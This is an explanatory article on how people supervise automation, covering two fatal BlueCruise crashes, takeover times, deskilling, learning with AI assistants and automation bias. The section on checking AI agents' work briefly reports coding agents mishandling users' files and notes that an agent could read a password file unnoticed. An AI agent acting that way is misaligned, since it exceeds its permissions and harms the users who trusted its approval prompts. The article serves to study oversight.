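With only 14 drivers, one person can have a large effect on the results. One driver was responsible for 12 of the 16 warnings that led to a lockout. The fall in escalations is based on only 72 events. The results may not apply to systems that watch the driver's eyes, and a month is too short to show how someone behaves after owning a car for years. Volunteers who know a camera is recording them may be more careful than usual, so ordinary drivers could be worse.

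The trials also didn't measure whether these habits caused crashes. The IIHS says the effect on safety is hard to determine, partly because drivers' lapses became more frequent while each reminder grew shorter. Other research has found that crash risk rises the longer a driver's attention wanders. But if lapses come close enough together, the moments of attention between them may be of little use.

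### Five seconds in San Antonio

One of the two hands-free crashes on which the NTSB reported in 2026 happened in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024. A 44-year-old man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E on a motorway with BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, switched on. At 74.7 mph, his car hit a Honda that was standing still in his lane, and the Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the collision. The Ford recorded where its driver was looking in the last five seconds before the crash.

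The Ford driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A camera on the steering column tracked his eyes. At 74.7 mph a car travels about 110 feet (33 metres) a second, so the duration of each glance shows how far he travelled during it.

| Where he looked | Seconds | Feet travelled | Feet left before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 | 153 | 394 |
| Road | 0.4 | 44 | 351 |
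| Screen | 1.6 | 175 | 175 |
| Road | 0.4 | 44 | 131 |
| Screen | 1.0 | 110 | 22 |
| Road | 0.2 | 22 | 0 |

He travelled about 438 feet while looking at the screen and 110 feet while looking at the road. (One passage of the NTSB's report gives 0.4 seconds as the total for all three glances at the road, but the full list adds up to one second. The camera system recorded only five readings a second, so the individual durations are approximate.)

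Even with the hardest braking, the car would have needed about 208 feet to stop from that speed, under the assumptions the NTSB makes in a similar calculation. At the end of his first glance at the road, the driver had 351 feet left. To stop in time, he would have had to recognise the danger and start braking hard within about 1.3 seconds. By his second glance he was too close to stop, although he might still have steered around the Honda or hit it more slowly.

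His best opportunity had come earlier. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for the last 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. At least some of its lights were probably on. Ahead of the Ford, the driver of a Chevrolet without cruise control saw the Honda in time and changed lanes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver in the Ford could also have identified the hazard and at least begun to avoid it.

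A glance of 0.4 seconds can be long enough to spot a hazard if the driver expects one. The NTSB cites an experiment in which half the driving scenes contained hazards. To identify 80% of the scenes correctly, younger participants needed to see them for about a quarter of a second, and older participants for just under half a second. In another experiment, only 1% of scenes contained hazards, and people given a brief look at each scene missed 57% of the sudden, obvious ones. The driver in San Antonio was on a nearly empty motorway at night, where he had little reason to expect a stationary car.

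### Why the alerts stopped

BlueCruise alerted the driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. At the second alert he was still nearly 900 feet from the Honda, but three seconds later he was looking at the screen. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash.

He received no alerts in the last five seconds because Ford had set the system to respond only after five continuous seconds of looking away. Any glance at the road restarted the timer, even one lasting 0.2 seconds. Each of his three glances at the road was long enough to restart it, so the system classified him as attentive throughout. None of his glances at the screen exceeded the two-second limit in the American guidelines either, but he spent dangerously little time looking at the road between them.

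Under this rule, a driver could in theory look at the screen for 4.8 seconds, look up for 0.2 seconds, and repeat this for the whole trip without receiving an alert. They would spend 96% of the time looking away from the road. At 74.7 mph, they would travel about 526 feet during each look at the screen.

The car was unlikely to make up for the driver's inattention. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph, because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars and make the car brake without reason. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a system for avoiding crashes, but it did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was switched on but did not detect a hazard.

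The driver had owned the car since it was new, driven it nearly 12,000 miles and understood how BlueCruise worked, so the NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor. He told Ford that he was definitely paying attention to the road, but acknowledged he might have glanced at the screen. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," referring to the Honda.

The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. Moray and Inagaki's objection is weaker here than usual, because the evidence of poor monitoring includes a record of where the driver was looking as well as the hazard he missed. It is less certain how much BlueCruise contributed to his behaviour, since people also look at navigation screens when driving without automation. The trials with Volvos and Teslas make it plausible that he would have looked at the road more without BlueCruise,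 but five seconds of one man's driving is too little evidence to establish that.

### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

The second crash happened at 3:16 am on 3 March 2024, in a motorway work zone in Philadelphia. A 23-year-old woman was using BlueCruise in another Mach-E at about 72 mph, where the limit was 45. The car hit a Hyundai that had stopped behind a disabled Toyota, and the drivers of both stationary cars died. Again, neither the driver nor the automation responded before the impact.

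The camera data were quite different from those in San Antonio. According to the system, the driver was looking through the windscreen for all of the last five seconds, and it classified her as attentive with high confidence. But a picture from two seconds before the crash shows her left hand holding a dark, rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB thinks it was probably a phone.

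Investigators tested whether BlueCruise could distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone. They put another driver in the same model of car, copied the woman's position and had him look at a phone held above the steering wheel. Every time, the system recorded him as looking at the road, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. Its camera sat on the steering column and pointed at his face, so the phone was out of view. The system did detect when he looked just below the windscreen.

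The test shows that a driver could have used a phone in this position without receiving an alert, but it doesn't prove that the woman was reading hers. Records show she was not calling or texting at the time, but investigators could not examine the phone to see whether she was using an app. She had received one alert for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash.

Alcohol makes it harder to judge how much the automation contributed to the crash. The NTSB estimated from a hospital blood test that the driver's blood alcohol level during the crash was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre. Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at 0.08. She had also used cannabis, which may have made the impairment worse. Someone in that condition might have failed to notice the stopped cars even without a phone or BlueCruise.

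Speeding also gave the driver less time to react. The road curved, and the Hyundai was visible from at least 524 feet away if no traffic blocked the view. At 71 mph, that gave her about five seconds, compared with nearly eight at the 45 mph speed limit. Another car had just swerved around the stopped vehicles and may have hidden them for part of that time. The NTSB also concluded that the Ford's collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to help at the speed limit.

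BlueCruise let her drive at this speed. Ford offered a form of cruise control that adjusts to the speed limit, but did not require drivers to use it with BlueCruise. Even that version let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit. The woman told police that the car was in "auto drive" and that she thought she was going no faster than 64 mph.

The NTSB named impairment and distraction as the probable cause, and linked the distraction to overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. Speeding contributed, as did Ford's decision to allow it. Because the Philadelphia crash had so many possible causes, it is weaker evidence than the San Antonio crash that automation makes people inattentive, but it is stronger evidence that facing forward is a poor measure of attention. Even without the phone, the camera could detect only where the driver was looking, not whether she had noticed the cars ahead.

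### Ford's reply

Ford told the industry news site WardsAuto that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". In a statement carried by ArcaMax, the company called alcohol impairment a key factor.

Alcohol was involved in both crashes. In Philadelphia, the driver supervising BlueCruise was impaired. In San Antonio, police found no sign of intoxication in the Ford's driver, but the driver of the stationary Honda had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment. That might explain why the Honda had stopped in the middle of a motorway, though investigators could not be sure. It does not explain why the Ford's driver failed to see it. Ford told the Reuters reporter David Shepardson that the Mach-E driver was impaired in one of the two crashes.

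Ford's point about defects is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because the timer restarted after 0.2 seconds as Ford had designed it to, and the NTSB criticised that design. The NTSB asked Ford to make its system count repeated short glances and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it. When Shepardson reported on the case, the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, had three investigations of BlueCruise pending.

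### What a person can do about a lapse

Parasuraman and colleagues' participants noticed failures well when they had no other task, so someone who has to watch a machine is likely to gain more from removing a competing task than from resolving to concentrate. A driver can choose a charging station before setting off, or leave the motorway to look for one. Someone who wants to follow an AI agent's actions as they happen can close their email first.

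Breaks help with long watches. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the usual decline. A driver alone in a car can't hand the watch over to someone else, but can stop for a rest, or switch the system off and steer for a while to have something to do. Steering is still work, though, so it doesn't replace rest when the driver is tired.

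These are signs that a person is no longer watching closely enough:

- Reminders come more often, but the person clears them faster and goes straight back to what they were doing.
- They do things with the machine on that they would not attempt while doing the task themselves, such as typing a message at 70 mph.
- They can't say what the machine did in the last half minute, or what is in the next lane.
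- An alert surprises them because they thought they had been paying attention.

Something can be wrong even when a system gives no alerts. In the last five seconds before each of the Ford crashes, the car's camera system classified the driver as attentive.

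## Taking back control: awareness, reaction time and practised skill

To take over from an automated system, a person must notice that they are needed, understand the situation, choose an action and carry it out well. Suppose a Level 2 car stops steering in roadworks because it can no longer find the lane markings. The driver has to notice the car drifting, see where the lane now goes and whether there is a lorry alongside, decide whether to steer or brake, and do it smoothly enough to keep control. Failing at any one of these steps can cause a crash.

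NASA slides on why people cope badly with automation failures distinguish between noticing a problem and understanding it. Their example of a failure to notice is the San Francisco-bound Boeing 747 whose crew had not been monitoring engine thrust before it dived. Help with one part of taking back control may not improve the others. An alarm can prompt a driver to act without showing where the hazard is, and an hour in a simulator can improve someone's steering without making them look up any sooner.

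People can lose track of what is happening within minutes of handing over a task, but their skill at doing it may take months or years to fade.

### Out of the loop

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested whether people who let a program make decisions are slower to decide for themselves when it fails. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey. Some worked without help, and some left every decision to the program. In three intermediate conditions, the program recommended an option, acted once the person agreed, or acted unless the person objected. Then the program failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

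People who had left everything to the program took longer to decide after it failed than people who had worked without it. They also had a poorer understanding of what the facts about the journey meant for the decision, which is one kind of situation awareness, though they knew the basic facts as well as anyone else. Keeping people more involved reduced the problem. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause is a shift from active to passive processing, since someone who has to choose a route thinks harder about the traffic than someone who watches a program choose it.

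Given this result, telling people to pay attention seems inadequate, because the participants had paid enough attention to know the facts. Similarly, someone who approves each step of an AI agent's plan may be able to list the files it changed but not explain why it changed them. However, the experiment measured slower decisions in a simulated task, where a delay did no harm, so we can't use it to estimate how often being out of the loop causes accidents.

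How well a person takes back control may also depend on which part of the task they kept. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people share a computer-based control task with a program. The task involved monitoring displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. People benefited most when the program carried out the chosen option, but only while it worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. So someone who has made all the decisions may still be unprepared to carry them out.

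Keeping control of a single decision may help people stay alert. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) studied 12 professional pilots on a simulated mission. In the partly automated condition, the computer found and identified the target while the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. Faster responses on a monitoring task do not show that pilots would take over successfully.

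In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Endsley (2018) generalised from such research to what she calls the automation conundrum, in which the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to have the information they need and be able to take over. Bainbridge had already reached much the same conclusion by argument. Testing whether it holds as a general rule requires the combined results of many experiments.

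### Does more automation make its failures worse?

Researchers have proposed that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails (described in Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, 2020). They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

The degree of automation rises as the machine does more of the work at one stage or takes on later stages. A navigation program gathers information when it displays traffic reports, analyses it when it marks the slow roads, and chooses an action when it picks a route. A car that drives the route carries out the action.

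The same team tested the effect in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means the rankings agreed perfectly, −1 means one was the reverse of the other, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
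|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures describe how consistently the results pointed in one direction, not how large the effects were, so a correlation of −0.34 does not mean that people performed a third worse. Five of the nine experiments on failure found worse performance with more automation, and the rest found little or no harm. The result for workload fell just short of statistical significance.

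The trade-off looked sharpest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that covered this shift, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, and members of the meta-analysis team conducted both.

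According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, researchers had assumed that a medium degree of automation would provide most of the benefits while keeping people at least partly in the loop. The meta-analysis found no degree of automation below which this drawback disappeared. It suggested that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

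Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that most of the participants were students doing laboratory tasks they had just learned. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four, worsened it in another and made no difference in two. Only one measured performance after a failure, and it found no relationship with the level of automation. The experiments with professionals therefore gave the lumberjack effect almost no support, but they had hardly tested its prediction about performance after a failure.

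Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear crews in a full simulator of a power plant. Software did varying amounts of the work as the crews followed procedures. More automation did not make the crews worse at dealing with failures, and their situation awareness rose.

Wickens and colleagues are most persuasive in their reply when they point out that a valve in the simulated plant failed, while the software that helped the crews kept working. This is like testing whether drivers can manage without a satnav by closing a road but leaving the satnav on. Good software might well help a crew find a broken valve, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when the software itself is wrong.

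Their second main objection is that the study measured awareness by asking crews how important various readings were, not what the readings were at the time. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing that it is open. The study also had only eight crews in each group, and the crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Wickens and colleagues say it is still an open question how far the effect applies to experts in realistic work, and they do not claim that these points prove them right.

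So far, the lumberjack effect is better established for beginners than for experts. Many users of AI agents are probably more like the students than the nuclear crews, since they have little training in the system and no rehearsed procedure for when it fails.

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), a later air traffic control experiment, suggests that a simple aid can help people when more advanced automation fails, provided the aid itself stays reliable. The aid highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict. When both the aid and the advanced automation failed, people were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to know where to look. A backup is therefore most useful if it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the system it backs up.

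### How long drivers take to respond

Driving researchers have measured takeovers more often than anyone else. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The overall average was about 2.7 seconds, but individual averages ranged from 0.7 seconds to nearly 20.

Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual alert alone or no alert. Holding a device or doing something that required looking away slowed them down. The effect of previous takeovers is a reason for caution about all these times, because a participant who has just had two emergencies expects another, while a car's owner may not have had one for a year.

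An average takeover time of 2.7 seconds is of little use for judging safety without the times of the slowest drivers. If nine out of ten drivers take over in 2 seconds and the tenth takes 9 seconds, the average is 2.7 seconds. With 5 seconds' warning, the tenth driver would respond too late, even though the warning is almost twice as long as the average takeover time. At 70 mph, that driver would travel more than 900 feet before responding.

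Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times varied more when the average was longer. A condition that slows typical drivers a little, such as having a phone in hand, may therefore slow the slowest drivers much more. If a designer lengthens the warning by a second because the average rose by a second, more drivers than before could still have too little time to take over.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Some of the slow drivers could presumably have responded faster if necessary. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, a review that applies such research to office work, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) list a lack of time pressure and multitasking as causes of slow takeovers. A long takeover time may mean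 that a driver was unable to respond faster or merely saw no reason to hurry, and only the first is a danger in itself.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2022) pooled 48 articles on cars that let drivers do other things until the car signals them to take over. Drivers took over less well when they had been doing another task, especially one that used the same abilities as driving, such as looking and handling things. The evidence that shorter warnings impaired performance was weak. Giving drivers extra information during the takeover did not help.

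Takeover time is usually measured up to the moment the driver first steers or brakes, so it doesn't measure how well they do it. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers in a simulator took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after automation switched off. At 70 mph, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. Slightly unsteady steering is safe on most roads, but it may not be in a narrow lane through roadworks.

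Many of these experiments also gave drivers a clear request to take over, so the drivers didn't have to notice for themselves that they needed to act. A Level 2 car may not give such a request. In both of the BlueCruise crashes, the car drove into a stationary vehicle without prompting the driver to act, so a takeover time measured from an alert would not have shown how quickly the driver would respond.

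### Seeing the obstacle and waiting for the car

A driver can also see a hazard in good time and not act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied this in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. The drivers supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for about 30 minutes. Then they came upon a stationary car or a bag in their lane and had to intervene because the automation would not avoid it.

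Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

Victor and colleagues attribute these crashes to a mismatch between what the drivers expected of the car and what it could do. The drivers had noticed the object, and steering around it required no unusual skill, but they waited because they did not understand that the car would not deal with it. Half an hour of smooth driving had apparently influenced them more than the instructions. In other research, drivers similarly forgot limitations they had read about but never encountered.

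The rate on public roads is probably not 28%. People on a test track may assume that the organisers won't let them come to harm, which would make them more willing to wait. But they had only half an hour's experience with the car, and an owner with a year of uneventful trips has more reason to trust it. Whatever the exact rate, the experiment is strong evidence that watching the road is not enough.

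It also shows a limit of driver monitoring systems, which use cameras and sensors to infer whether a driver is paying attention. These drivers would have passed any check of where they were looking or whether they were holding the wheel. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build cars that don't depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to stay active.

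Drivers can simplify the decision to brake by settling in advance when they will do it. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake uses up the distance needed to stop if it doesn't. It is safer to brake where they would have braked without the automation, even if the car was sometimes about to slow down anyway. Thinking "it has probably seen that" is a warning sign when nothing the car has done supports it.

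### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose skills they didn't use. Airline pilots are a good group for testing this, because they learned to fly by hand and then spent years supervising automation that does most of the flying.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. As the pilots flew, the researchers graded them and asked what they were thinking about.

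The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising instrument failures.

So a pilot might hold the aircraft perfectly level and not know where it was going. What had weakened was closer to the understanding that people lacked in the experiment by Endsley and Kiris than to the manual skill that people usually associate with deskilling. But these pilots had trouble forming that understanding even when they were flying the aircraft themselves.

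Pilots who said their minds wandered more often while the automation was on tended to do worse at these mental tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep such skills if they stay mentally involved in supervising, which would be useful because airlines can't let crews fly every approach by hand. But this is a correlation among 16 pilots, and those who never had a good grasp of navigation might also find it harder to stay interested in it. The researchers had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost.

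Control skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand using basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. The study compared groups of pilots and didn't track individuals over time, but its results suggest that hand-flying skill doesn't stay sharp without practice. Casner's pilots may have kept enough skill to fly acceptably while losing some of their finer control.

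Practice therefore has to include the thinking that automation does for pilots. Turning off the autopilot but leaving the map on lets them practise flying by hand, but not navigating. They can practise navigation on a normal flight, with everything switched on, by predicting the next step before the display shows it.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves. One measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

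Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared this rate before and after doctors began working with such a system, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland, who used the system for some examinations and not for others once it was introduced. The main comparison includes only examinations without AI, to measure how well the doctors did on their own.

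| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, or about one patient in 17. The margin of error ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

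But the study was observational. Nobody assigned some doctors to work with AI and others to work without it, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. The workload, for example, rose 74%, from 795 examinations in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill.

The last row of the table is also hard to explain by lost skill alone. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. If AI helps detection, as trials have generally found, something else may have lowered the rate for everyone, such as the workload or a healthier set of patients. Alternatively, the doctors may have begun searching less carefully in all their examinations, and the AI made up for only part of that.

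Three months is a short time to forget something practised thousands of times, and a change of habit seems at least as likely. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may move the camera a little faster, or wait for a box, on days when none will appear. That habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of the ability to recognise an adenoma. The study counted results but didn't test the doctors' perception, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

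If AI caused the fall, regular manual practice may not be enough to prevent one, because these doctors were still doing nearly half of their examinations without the system, far more manual practice than an airline pilot gets. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then have them all work without it. In the meantime, a clinic can track each doctor's unassisted detection rate, as long as it compares similar patients and workloads.

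### Skills that people never learn

The pilots and doctors learned their skills before they used the machines. Someone who starts with the machine may never develop the skill. This difference matters when the machine fails, because an expert who is out of practice can usually recover a skill faster than a beginner can learn it. The expert also has some memory of what good performance was like, while a beginner may not know that anything is missing.

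Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI help affects learning in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial from the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All were given programming tasks with Trio, but only half could ask an AI assistant for help, including finished code. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on what they had just used.

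The group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding out why code doesn't work). Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The time saving was small partly because some of them spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think probably helped them learn.

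How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | Below 40% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | Below 40% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | Below 40% |
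| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 65% or more |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 65% or more |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% or more |

People who asked only about concepts were also the second fastest, after those who had the assistant write everything. They ran into many errors and worked through them. Two people in the table let the assistant write the code and still learned, by asking it questions about the code afterwards. So getting code from AI may harm learning less than not having to understand the code.

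The groups are very small, and people chose their own way of working. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more able, and might have learned well however they worked. The researchers randomised only access to AI, which reduced learning on average. The advice about how to use AI is a reasonable guess, and testing it would require another trial in which researchers assign the methods.

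The quiz also came right after a short session, so it could not measure what people would have known after months of using the library. The assistant was a chat window, so people at least had to ask for each piece of code. An agent that writes and runs whole programs requires less thought, and Shen and Tamkin expect it to affect learning more. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on an exam that everyone sat without AI, so their practice results did not show that they could do the work themselves. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, though its users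 did no better on the exam than students who had practised without AI.

A manager or teacher can't easily tell from finished work whether its author understands it. The author may not understand it if they can't explain why a piece of their code is there, paste each error message back into the assistant without reading it, or can't start when the assistant is unavailable.

### Which skills are safe to let go

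People have always given up skills that tools made unnecessary, often with good results. Few drivers can start a car with a crank handle, and few programmers can write the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs. Keeping a skill takes time that people could spend on something else, so a programmer who practised machine code every week would probably be a worse programmer.

Not all skill loss is harmful. A person can safely lose a skill if they won't have to take over when the machine fails or judge its work. A passenger in a Level 4 car can forget how to drive, but the driver of a Level 2 car still has to be able to take over, however rarely the car needs help. The owner of a robot vacuum does have to judge its work, but may be able to do so even after forgetting the best way to vacuum a rug.

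People may also need a skill again after they have lost it. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring its students to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation had made it seem obsolete. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt the satellites. It could do so because books and teachers still existed. A company that automates a procedure and loses the last employee who understood it may have neither. Vu and colleagues describe this risk in office work, where successful automation leads people to rely on the system and lose their knowledge of the process.

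Not everyone has to keep the skill. Most programmers can ignore machine code because specialists maintain the compilers and can be reached when one goes wrong. Before letting a skill lapse, an organisation can ask who would step in, when that person last did the task without the machine, and whether they could arrive in time. A specialist who needs two days to respond may be adequate for a faulty payroll run, but could not help with a failure during a flight.

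Programming with AI only partly meets the condition. Someone who no longer types code may not need to remember its punctuation, but they still need to recognise mistakes if they have to approve what an agent writes. That skill is close to the debugging ability that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

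## Checking work that an AI agent has already done

Someone who checks an AI agent's finished work can take their time, unlike a driver supervising a Level 2 system. But they did not watch the work being done, so they have to judge it from what the agent left behind.

When an agent asks for approval before taking a step, the person can prevent an error completely by refusing, which is valuable when nobody could undo it. But they have to judge the action from a description while the agent waits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, notes that permission prompts show the command and not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. In 31 of the reports, the user had approved an action from a prompt like this, which didn't give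 them enough information to judge it. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking.

Checking the finished work can't replace these approvals, because some actions leave no trace in it. For example, an agent can read a file of passwords while writing good code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, so knowing about the danger does not seem to be enough to make developers look closely.

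In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) report interviews with 17 experienced developers who, besides reviewing an agent's finished work, limited in advance what it could do, planned the work with it and watched it in progress. The review is the last chance to catch mistakes that these other steps did not prevent or reveal.

### Automation bias

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both kinds of error that automation bias causes. People make omission errors when they miss what the machine did not point out, and commission errors when they follow its wrong advice. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its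 red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid gave no prompt for six of the events and a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the gauges or map on the same screen contradicted them.

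Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But their supervision added almost nothing, because following the aid every time would have given 88 correct responses. The students corrected between five and six of its 12 errors and went wrong on about five of the 88 events it handled correctly.

On average, the students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so overestimating its reliability can't explain why they followed its wrong instructions. Students who felt it had relieved them of responsibility tended to follow more of those instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. The correlation doesn't establish cause, and the students gave their opinions after the task, but it suggests that people can doubt a machine and still leave the job to it.

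Trained pilots have made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. Afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

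More recent research covers AI advice in medicine, finance and public administration. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants. In one of these, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists, and even among the most experienced it fell from 82% to 46%.

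Three of the studies found no automation bias. In one, people deciding whether to end teachers' contracts were more inclined to act on a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. They apparently followed the advice more because it matched a stereotype than because it came from a machine.

These studies most often measure automation bias by how often people agree with wrong advice. This can exaggerate the problem, because some people would have made the same mistake without advice. Skitka and colleagues avoided this for errors of omission by testing other students on the same events without the aid. They could not do this for errors of commission, because students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow.

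Romeo and Conti also cite earlier research in which people were more likely to trust automation too much when its output was harder to verify. People may accept hard-to-check output because they are overwhelmed, or because they have decided, sometimes correctly, that checking it isn't worth the effort.

### When a check pays

Four quantities determine whether a check is worth making:

- *p* is the chance that the work contains an error.
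- *d* is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one.
- *L* is the loss if the error gets through.
- *c* is the cost of the check.

Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the person pays *c* every time and still suffers the loss when the check misses an error, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The check pays when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

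*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and finds half of all errors, and a missed error takes 500 minutes (roughly a working day) to fix. The check then saves time on average if *p* is greater than 2 ÷ (0.5 × 500), which is 0.8%, or one error in 125 pieces of work. The table shows how changing one quantity at a time affects this threshold.

| Case | The check pays if the chance of error is above |
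|---|---|
| 2-minute check, finds half of errors, loss of 500 minutes | 0.8% |
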